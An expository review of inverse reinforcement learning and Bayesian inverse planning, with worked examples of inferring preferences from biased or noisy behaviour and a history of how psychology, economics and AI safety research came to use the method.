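# Inferring values from biased behaviour: inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning and models of human irrationality

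## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do. The researcher assumes a model of how people choose, then searches for the goals that would make the recorded choices likely. Economists and cognitive scientists use similar methods, and since about 2015 AI safety researchers have asked whether machines could use IRL to learn what people value. One obstacle is that people repeatedly make the same mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about their values, because the most obvious explanation of a daily cigarette is that the person wants one.

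### A walk to dinner

Evans and colleagues study the problem on a map of a few streets, where someone walks to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut chain. Each position on the map is a *state*. Each step to a neighbouring position is an *action*, and a transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a clear street, a step to the next corner succeeds with probability 1. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid on which every step has some chance of moving the walker sideways. A *reward function* R(s,a), which some papers call a utility function, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later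 rewards, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In the standard IRL problem, the researcher knows everything in the MDP except the rewards.

An observer can hope to learn a person's *policy* by watching them. The policy is the rule that determines which action the person takes in each state, or with what probability. The *planner* is the process that turns the person's reward function into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, and they put all of a person's rationality and irrationality into p. Two people who want the same dinner may walk different routes because one of them thinks only two blocks ahead, while others may walk the same route for different reasons. To infer R from π, the observer therefore has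 to account for p.

Linking rewards to choices takes one more quantity, the value of an action, Q(s,a). This is the reward the action brings at once plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, if they go on to act as well as possible:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose someone values the café at 10 and a donut at 6, each block of walking subtracts 1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The café is three blocks west and a donut store is one block east. Heading west has value 10 − 3 = 7, and heading east has value 6 − 1 = 5.

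A perfect planner would go west every time. Real walkers do not, so the usual model lets them err, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each action's probability is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule, and the assumption that people follow it is called *Boltzmann rationality*. The number β is the rationality parameter (Evans and colleagues write α). With a gap of 2 between west and east, the person goes west 50% of the time if β = 0, 73% if β = 0.5, 88% if β = 1, and 98% if β = 2. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the probabilities. Because β multiplies the gap, its value is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Doubling every reward and halving β produces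 the same observable behaviour.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives why the function should be an exponential rather than some other curve that rises with value. The first step of the derivation goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. The derivation assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. For any three actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to b, times that of b to c, must equal that of a to c. So the function that turns differences into ratios must turn sums into products, and among increasing functions only the exponential does that.

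The assumption breaks down when options are similar. If a second, identical donut store opens next to the first, the softmax rule doubles the odds that someone chooses a donut, though nobody's taste has changed. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents, which leaves open how well they describe people. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say plainly that the assumption that humans are rational is false. They attribute its appeal to its generality. A researcher who knows what each outcome is worth to a person can use the theory to predict what that person will do in any new situation, whereas a list of particular biases gives little guidance about which of them will matter there.

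### Running the rule backwards

The softmax rule goes from wants to actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The prior, P(R), is how plausible the observer found each reward function before seeing any actions, and P(actions | R) is the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed choices. Cognitive scientists call this procedure Bayesian inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it as an account of how people infer the goals and beliefs behind each other's actions.

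Suppose a café and a donut store stand side by side, so walking distance no longer matters. The observer considers two hypotheses, initially equally likely, that the person prefers the café by 1 unit of reward or that they prefer the donut store by 1 unit. If β = 2, then under either hypothesis the person picks the place they prefer with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the other place with probability 0.12.

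On Monday the person eats at the café, which raises the observer's probability that they prefer it from 0.50 to (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88. On Tuesday they eat there again, which raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. Each dinner at the café multiplies the odds that they prefer it by e², about 7.4, and each dinner at the donut store divides those odds by the same amount, so one dinner at each leaves the odds unchanged.

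### Noise and bias

If the person actually prefers the café and follows the softmax rule for a hundred evenings, they will eat at the café about 88 times and at the donut store about 12 times. The 12 lapses cancel the evidence from 12 of the café dinners, and the remaining 76 leave the observer practically certain of the right answer. Random error slows the inference without biasing it, and more data makes up for it.

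A *bias* is a systematic departure from the choices that would best serve a person's reward function. Suppose the same person, who still prefers the café, gives in to the sight of the donuts on seven evenings out of ten. The record then has four more donut dinners than café dinners, so the odds that the person prefers donuts are e⁸ to 1, or roughly 3,000 to 1. After another ten evenings like these, the odds are about nine million to one. More data makes the inference worse here, because each repeat of the mistake counts as further evidence that the person prefers donuts.

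Letting the algorithm estimate β along with the preference doesn't help either. Its best fit would be a preference for donuts with β at about 0.85. This model correctly predicts that the person chooses donuts for dinner 70% of the time, but it gets the preference backwards, as in the smoker example.

Evans and colleagues asked subjects to interpret short walks through their restaurant map and found little support for the idea that people infer what someone values most from what that person chooses most often.

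People also err in consistent directions, which a random noise term cannot represent. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Anyone who knows about it will conclude that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. A model with only random error provides no basis for favouring that explanation over the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

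False beliefs and forgetting can also lead IRL to infer the wrong preferences. In an essay on the problems caused by mistaken models of people in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes people know everything relevant would naturally infer that this person wanted a walk. By the same logic, it might infer that someone who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords likes resetting them.

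They also ran the calculation for a procrastinator, Alice, who cares about a tedious job but has nine days to do it and leaves it until the last. In their set-up, a fully rational person would either do the job on day one or never do it. A model of rational choice plus noise therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice cares little about the job, and after six days it assigns very high probability to that conclusion. When she does the job on day nine, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the only remaining explanation for the whole sequence is that Alice acts more or less at random.

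Sometimes a bias changes behaviour in ways that a model without that bias can't reproduce, however it is fitted, which makes the bias easier to detect. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They gave a standard IRL procedure the true rewards for reaching the goal and for collisions, and let it fit β, a rate of purely random actions, the discount factor and an invented bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also drove over only the first of two icy patches, whereas the original had driven over both about equally often. The team chose this single scenario to show that such failures exist, and the driver was a program. The smoker and the donut eater are harder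 cases because the wrong model predicts their behaviour well.

### Doing better than the person

Predicting what people will do is enough for some purposes. A shop deciding how many donuts to bake doesn't need to know whether its customers regret eating them. Prediction is not enough when a machine has to act on what it infers. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues explain that one would then learn a reward function rather than copy the policy, because the reward function is a lasting cause of behaviour, while the policy is an effect that depends on circumstances. If the road to a café closes, a record of someone's old route is of little use, but a machine that knows the person wants to reach the café can still find another route.

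*Ambitious value learning* aims to infer from human behaviour a reward function that would be, in the words of *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, "safe to maximize" even for a very capable AI system. An earlier essay in the same series, *What is ambitious value learning?*, distinguishes this from imitation learning, which trains a system to act as people do and so can at best match them. A system that pursued a correct reward function more capably than people do could bring about outcomes that people want but cannot reach alone. The essay deliberately makes the task easier by assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including observations of a person in simulated worlds with false memories of their life so far.

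Even with those allowances, a system that is to do better than people must have some way of telling which of their actions were mistakes. If the seven donut dinners in the donut eater's ten evenings were lapses, a helpful assistant should book the café, but if the person loves donuts and went to the café three times out of guilt, it should not interfere with the donut dinners. The record is the same in both cases, and an imitator never has to choose between them because it only reproduces the seven-to-three split. Christiano therefore urged IRL researchers concerned with AI safety to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a policy better than the one a system learns from. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* adds an economic reason for wanting to exceed human performance: if safe methods cannot do so, developers will have an incentive to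 use unsafe ones that can.

Researchers have taken four positions on where an account of human mistakes could come from:

- Evans and colleagues write known biases into the planner, such as hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to overweight whatever is close in time), and infer the biases and the preferences together.
- Another approach, which Shah and colleagues put to the test, is to learn the planner from data with a neural network, so that nobody has to guess in advance which biases people have.
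- According to Armstrong and Mindermann, who prove an impossibility theorem on the point, behaviour alone cannot separate biases from values, and someone has to supply normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake.
- Work on teaching and communication that Ho and Griffiths review treats many actions as messages, which an observer should interpret by asking why a person who wanted to be understood would have chosen them.

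## How psychology and machine learning reached the same method

A computer scientist posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and psychologists at MIT presented the first version of Bayesian inverse planning in 2005. Both fields ran a model of planning backwards, and by 2007 both were using the softmax rule. The psychologists had read the computer scientists' work, so the two methods were not invented independently. The two groups differed mainly in purpose. The psychologists wanted to explain how people judge each other's motives, and a model can do that very well even when the judgements are wrong.

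### Rewards for machines

Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), Russell suggested using it to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also pointed out that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a policy does.

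The first algorithms came two years later, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. If the demonstrator always takes action a* in state s, the reward function has to satisfy

Q(s,a*) ≥ Q(s,a) for every other action a

and the same must hold in every other state. Take the walker from the previous section, who has a café three blocks to the west and a donut store one block to the east, with each block costing 1. If this person always goes west, then the café's value minus 3 must be at least the donut's value minus 1, so the café must be worth at least 2 more. Values of 10 and 6 pass the test, and so do 1,000 and 6. A reward function that is zero everywhere, walking included, passes too, because no action is then worse than any other.

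Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To resolve it, they picked, from all the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. The constraints are linear in the rewards, so linear programming can find such a function efficiently. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third works from a limited set of observed paths.

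Perfect optimality is a strict assumption about people. If the walker goes west on 99 evenings and east on one, the assumption implies that both directions are optimal, so the café must be worth exactly 2 more than the donut.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can often match an expert's performance without knowing the expert's true reward function. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum, applied to the total amount of each feature that the policy accumulates. A machine that accumulates the same amounts as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward function, but proved that its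 policy would still perform nearly as well as the expert's when judged by that function. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, engineers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. The engineers would have needed to know whether the 24 weights matched the pilot's actual preferences only if they had wanted the helicopter to fly better than the pilot.

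Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced Bayes' rule to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm returns a probability distribution over reward functions and models the expert with the softmax rule, so a few poor choices no longer rule out the correct reward function. Degeneracy is also less of a problem, because reward functions that explain the data equally well keep their prior odds. Ramachandran and Amir had in mind both training apprentices and cases where someone wants to know the preferences for their own sake.

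Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect, and assumed only that drivers are close to optimal. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the average features of the routes that drivers took. The maximum entropy principle selects the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, and so builds in the fewest further assumptions. Where actions have predictable results, this gives

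P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

The formula resembles the softmax rule but applies to whole routes. A driver might have three equally good routes to work, one that turns left at the first junction and two that turn right and split later. A driver who applies the softmax rule at each junction, comparing the best value available in each direction, takes the left-hand route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third, so the driver turns right two times in three merely because more routes lie on that side, much as a second donut store raised the odds of a donut. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a descendant of this method the most popular formulation of IRL.

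### Infants who expect efficiency

The psychologists started from the philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy for predicting how something will behave, which is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it believes and desires, and expect it to do whatever best serves its desires given its beliefs. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues looked for the beginnings of this strategy in infants who could not yet talk. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, took two of their experiments as its starting point.

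In a 1995 experiment, infants of about twelve months watched a circle move in a curve over an obstacle to reach another object. The obstacle's size varied, and the circle always took close to the shortest path over it. A second group saw the same curved movement with nothing in the way. Both groups then saw the circle, with a clear path, either repeat the curve or go straight. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. The first group looked longer at the curve, although that movement was familiar, while the second group looked equally at both.

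The other experiment, from 2002, used a box that lit up when someone pressed its top. Infants watched an adult press it with her forehead, either with her hands free or while she held a blanket around herself. A week later, most infants who had seen her hands free pressed the box with their own heads. Only a few of those who had seen her holding the blanket did so, and the rest used their hands. Using her forehead is sensible if her hands are busy, but if they are free, it makes sense only if it is part of what she is trying to do.

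Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants take a *teleological stance*, which relates an action to a goal and the physical situation without requiring infants to consider what the agent believes. An infant who knows two of these can work out the third. Baker and colleagues accepted their assumption that agents act efficiently, but objected that Gergely and Csibra treated the inference almost as a logical deduction. Because most behaviour is compatible with many goals, the group expected people to have some degree of confidence in each possible goal, and to become more confident as they see more.

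### The mouse and the cheese

Baker and colleagues modelled an observer who watches a mouse cross a box, represented as a grid of squares with a wall in it. The observer begins with a prior over the mouse's possible goals. A simple goal is to reach a particular square, and a complex goal is to reach it by way of another square, the via-point. The prior gives simple goals more weight, and there are far more complex goals than simple ones, so each complex goal starts with a small probability.

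The mouse can step in eight directions at a cost equal to the distance, or stay where it is at a cost of 1, and costs stop once it reaches its goal. The value of a square is minus the expected total cost from there to the goal. Q(s,a) is the value of the square that an action leads to, minus the cost of the action. The mouse's policy is to choose among actions by the softmax rule with parameter β. The expected costs here allow for the mouse's later errors, whereas the Q of the previous section assumed perfect choices from the next step on.

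The observer sees where the mouse goes but not which action it chose, so the probability of a path is

P(path | goal) = Π Σ P(s′|s,a) P(a | s, goal)

with the sum running over the actions that could have produced each step and the product running over the steps. In this box every step succeeds, so the result is a product of softmax probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | paths) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(path | goal)

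where the product now runs over all the paths the observer has seen. To predict what the mouse will do from a new starting place, the observer calculates the probability of a new path under each goal and averages these, weighting each goal by its posterior probability.

A few detours can overturn the prior. In an invented example, a simple goal starts out 20 times as likely as a complex one, the first path fits both equally well, and each later path is five times as likely under the complex goal. The odds in favour of the simple goal are 20 to 1 after the first path and 4 to 1 after the second. After the third path the complex goal is slightly more likely, by 5 to 4, and after the fourth it is ahead by about 6 to 1.

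Baker and colleagues tested the idea on sixteen adults, who learned that a mouse had been trained to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese. Each watched two series of four runs. In one, the mouse ran directly to the cheese from every starting place. In the other, it ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was identical in both series, and all eight runs passed through the same spot, so either kind of goal could logically explain either series. After each run, the observers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place. In the direct series, they always favoured the direct path. In the detour series, they favoured it at first, but their ratings shifted towards the indirect path with every further run, as the model predicts.

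The close numerical match is weak evidence by itself, because there were only eight average ratings to explain and Baker and colleagues fitted two parameters just to convert the model's odds into ratings. The gradual shift is more informative, since a purely deductive account doesn't explain why confidence would grow run by run. The model also reproduced the pattern of the infant results. After training with an obstacle, it assigned the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one. After training without an obstacle, it inferred a via-point and assigned the two paths about equal probability.

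### Which goals people consider

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) reported the larger test. Volunteers from MIT's pool watched dots, described as intelligent aliens, move through mazes. In the first experiment, sixteen people saw 99 partial paths towards goals marked A, B and C and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another sixteen saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted the alien's path from a new starting place.

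Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the prior over goals. One gave each alien a single fixed goal, a second let the goal change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal. They also tested a simple rule of thumb, under which the inferred goal is the one the alien moved towards in its latest step. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgements, calculated so that models with more parameters gain no unfair advantage.

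| Model of the alien's goal | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first experiment shows how much people's inferences about an agent's goal depend on the paths it did not take. Some walls had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When an alien walked around one of these walls, people thought B was less likely to be its goal than when it took the same path around a solid wall, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

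Even so, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in that experiment, 0.96 against 0.97. The difference came mostly from judgements made just after an alien had passed a wall with a gap, when its latest step fitted A and B equally. People who had seen it go around the wall still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb, which ignores the detour, rated them about the same. All the models agreed in most other trials, so this experiment's evidence that people take the whole path into account comes from fairly few cases. The evidence is stronger in the third experiment, where only the model with subgoals could explain why people expected an alien to repeat its detours.

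In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model cannot represent a change of mind, so it treats a sudden turn as noise and makes the alien seem more erratic. Fitting β to the donut eater's lapses had a similar effect. A low estimate of β can therefore reflect a gap in the model as well as randomness in the person.

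Baker and colleagues also checked, without using the human ratings, which prior best explained the aliens' paths. The changing-goal prior did best in the first two experiments and the subgoal prior in the third, and these were also the priors that best matched the ratings. People apparently adjust the kinds of goals they consider to fit the behaviour they see.

### When the agent cannot see everything

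In all of these experiments the alien knew the whole maze. The 2009 paper sketches a more general model, in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can see, and leaves it for later work. The formal tool is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent in a POMDP does not know the state of the world. It receives observations that depend on the state, uses them to update a probability for each possible state, and chooses its actions on the basis of those probabilities. An observer then has two unknowns to infer at once:

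P(belief, reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, reward) × P(belief, reward)

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built such a model, called Bayesian theory of mind, in 2011 and developed it further with Julian Jara-Ettinger in 2017. Their test scene is a campus with two parking spots for food trucks and three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) that might come. A hungry student leaves the office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find that truck in the far spot, even though it never appears. A model that assumed the student already knew which trucks were there would have to treat the trip around the corner as an error or a taste for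 walking, the same mistake that IRL makes with the person who travels to a closed café.

Including beliefs lets an observer infer more from behaviour, but it also makes the inference harder. Suppose that checking the far spot takes 2 units of effort, and let p be the student's probability that the Mexican truck is there. The walk is worthwhile if p times the extra value of Mexican food over Korean food exceeds 2. If the extra value is 4, p must be above one half, and if it is 20, p need only be above one tenth. An observer who sees only the walk therefore cannot tell whether the student was fairly hopeful of finding the truck or very keen on Mexican food. The model matched people's judgements well in both studies, though better for desires than for beliefs.

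Computer scientists and neuroscientists took up the same extension. In *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (2005), Verma and Rao used a single probabilistic model both to plan under partial observability and to infer the goals of an observed teacher. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) applies the idea to a neuroscience task in which a subject steers through virtual reality to catch fireflies. The method assumes that the agent knows the task's structure but may be wrong about its parameters, and infers what the agent believes. The first tests used simulated agents.

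### How independent the two fields were

Baker and colleagues already cited Ng and Russell in their 2005 mouse paper. They wrote that IRL was perhaps the closest existing method to the way people reason about intentions, and described their own framework as "similar in spirit to IRL". The difference, in their view, was that conventional IRL allowed almost any reward function, whereas people explain behaviour by a much narrower set of goals, most of them about reaching or avoiding objects and other agents. They listed "inverse reinforcement learning" as a keyword in their 2009 paper.

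Robotics and infant research also shared authors. Andrew Meltzoff, whose earlier work the forehead experiment extended, wrote with the computer scientists Rao and Shon about a Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots. Baker and colleagues cite this work. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe say they build on a similar framework by Verma and Rao.

Later IRL papers often cite Baker and colleagues for the assumption of Boltzmann rationality, but the group applied it more than invented it, since they wrote in 2007 that the softmax policy is "sometimes called a *Boltzmann policy*". The MIT group added quantitative comparisons between inverse planning and the judgements of human observers. In 2016, Jara-Ettinger and three colleagues widened the account with the *naive utility calculus*, the proposal that even children expect agents to weigh rewards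 against costs. For example, someone who walks three blocks to a café when there are donuts one block away reveals a stronger preference than someone who chooses between the two when they are next door to each other. Jara-Ettinger made the connection to IRL explicit in a 2019 article, *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*.

### The economists' version

Economists have a stronger claim to having reached the method independently. They had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the two fields as having separate origins and nearly the same mathematics. Rust wrote one of the founding papers of dynamic discrete choice, which extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices. It was published in 1987, eleven years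 before Russell's abstract.

In the economists' model, the softmax rule does not describe mistakes. The person always picks the best option, but cares about some things that the researcher cannot see. The reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), and only the person knows ε(a). If these hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the researcher will see the person choose each action with probability

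P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

This is the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. The value of a future choice changes slightly, from the largest Q to σ log Σ exp(Q/σ). If west is worth 7, east is worth 5 and σ = 1, the choice between them is worth about 7.13. The extra 0.13 comes from the evenings when the walker has a private reason to prefer the donut.

The two readings give the same choice probabilities but imply different advice. Suppose a person who prefers the café eats donuts on 12 evenings out of 100. Under Boltzmann rationality, those evenings are lapses. An economist would suppose that the person had a good reason to want a donut each time. A machine that always steered this person to the café would be correcting errors if the first reading is right, but ignoring real wishes if the second is.

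Economists also studied what people's choices fail to reveal about their rewards. Suppose we add 3 to the reward for any step that leads to a certain street corner and subtract 3 from the reward for any step that leaves it. With no discounting, the two changes cancel out for a walker who passes through the corner, so the new reward function produces the same behaviour as the old one. But if roadworks divert one of the steps that led to the corner to another street, the walker gains the extra 3 without losing it again, and the two reward functions can predict different routes. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this result, which limits Russell's argument that rewards carry over to new situations. The true reward function carries over, but one that merely fits the old behaviour may not. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state.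 Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after a change. They also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant.

### Three tests of success

Economists want to know how people would respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little past variation to use in predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could together leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

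Engineers want a reward function that makes a machine perform well. For example, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences with a model of 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

The psychologists judge a model by how well it agrees with human observers. The aliens in the 2009 mazes were dots on paths that the experimenters had designed, so a correlation of 0.97 between the model's judgments and the observers' cannot show that the observers were right about anyone's goals. Baker and colleagues wrote that human action may often be irrational, and that people may understand it through a mental model that is simpler than the real thing, as they do with the motion of physical objects. The experiments therefore support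 the claim that people assume rough rationality when they interpret one another. They do not show that people actually are roughly rational, and a machine that learns values from behaviour depends on whether they are.

The 2005 paper ends with a list of future challenges, including how to represent different types of agent, some of them irrational. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took up that challenge a decade later, but their aim was to infer people's preferences rather than to model observers' judgements.

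## The researchers who took the method into AI safety

Owain Evans published with the MIT psychologists before he worked on AI safety. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at MIT from 2008 to 2015, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a 2009 paper with Tomer Ullman, Baker, Tenenbaum and others on how observers work out whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another.

A year later, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum studied cases where the value of one thing depends on having another. A bicycle frame makes only one bicycle, whether it comes with two wheels or six. They asked 480 people questions such as this: if John chose a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days, should he now choose five of each, or eight beach days and two cruise days? Their model combined the softmax rule with utility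 functions from economics textbooks. As the model predicts, people treated goods that only work together differently from goods that can replace each other, but simple rules of thumb fitted their answers about as well. As in Baker's experiments, only the observers had to assume that people are rational.

Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), is about what people actually prefer, which makes that assumption a problem. One chapter models people who hold false beliefs and people whose plans are inconsistent over time. The thesis builds on economics, IRL and inverse planning, and Roger White, a philosopher, and Vikash Mansinghka, a machine learning researcher, supervised it. In 2015 Evans moved to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied long-term risks to humanity.

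Andreas Stuhlmüller had been interested in the effects of AI since his teens. In the Latent Space interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he recalls studying cognitive science because it was the closest subject to AI he could find. He took his doctorate in Tenenbaum's group at MIT and then joined Noah Goodman's lab at Stanford, where people build probabilistic models of thought and language. The method therefore reached AI safety partly through at least one researcher who had gone into cognitive science because of AI.

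### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a competition for AI safety grants in 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams had been chosen from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Evans and Stuhlmüller's project received $227,212, Stuart Russell's $342,727 and Long Ouyang's $99,750, together about a tenth of the money.

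*AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) reprints the summary of the first project, *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*. Existing algorithms assumed that people plan optimally, but people procrastinate and choose worse routes than Google Maps. Evans and Stuhlmüller proposed algorithms that would learn people's preferences despite this. They planned to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgements about their preferences. They also planned to ask whether the approach could "enable an AI to learn the entirety of human values".

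By September 2016 the project had produced two papers, including the one with Goodman that models biases and preferences together. Their tests used small invented scenarios. Hundreds of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, judged what the characters preferred, and the researchers treated these judgements as a "gold standard" for simple, everyday situations. As in Baker and colleagues' experiments, a model's agreement with observers can't show that the observers are right. This is presumably why the proposal had promised to ask people about their own preferences.

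The grant also supported an online textbook, *agentmodels.org*, with a free software library for building biased agents and inferring their preferences. The team hoped the textbook would bring new people into AI safety. An earlier online textbook co-written by Goodman had attracted people to cognitive science, and the team had anecdotal evidence that explanatory writing about AI safety could draw people into that field too. Evans was doubtful about the question of all of human values by 2018, when he told Davey (*Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, 2018) that separating biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general.

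### Berkeley

Russell had proposed IRL himself, but he still needed an account of human limitations. Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reprints his grant summary, in which he points out that nobody should take our failure to cure cancer as evidence that we don't care about it. An algorithm that assumed people plan perfectly would infer that we don't care.

The proposal's main idea was *cooperative* IRL, a game between a person who has an objective and a robot that tries to satisfy it without at first knowing what it is. In ordinary IRL the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching, but in the cooperative version the person also has a reason to teach. Russell's group proved that the best way to teach can differ from the best way to do the task. Russell planned to combine this with *bounded optimality*, the study of how an agent should act when it has limited time and computing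 power. On that view, some apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save effort.

About twenty doctoral students took Russell's course on the subject in spring 2016, which led to a weekly research meeting. That summer Open Philanthropy gave over $5.5 million for a new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. Its founding investigators included the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who later reviewed inverse models of behaviour with Ho, and the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Abbeel is known for his work on apprenticeship learning. The Berkeley students Rohin Shah and Noah Gundotra worked with Dragan and Abbeel on learning biases from data.

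The Oxford and Berkeley researchers soon developed ties. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes a value alignment project that the two institutes led jointly, and according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), Evans was a visiting scholar at CHAI in 2019. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

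### Ought's change of direction

Stuhlmüller left academia after Stanford because he wanted to build tools that help people reason. He told Latent Space that academics can't easily hire great engineers and that they work from one paper to the next. He thought it was too early for a company, so he founded Ought, a non-profit research lab.

Evans and Stuhlmüller had already begun a project in which a machine would predict what a person would conclude after thinking for longer, instead of modelling the person's mistakes and correcting for them. In the case of the donut eater, the machine would predict what the person would say about the seven donut dinners after careful thought, without having to explain them. Because careful judgements take a long time to collect, the machine would learn from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

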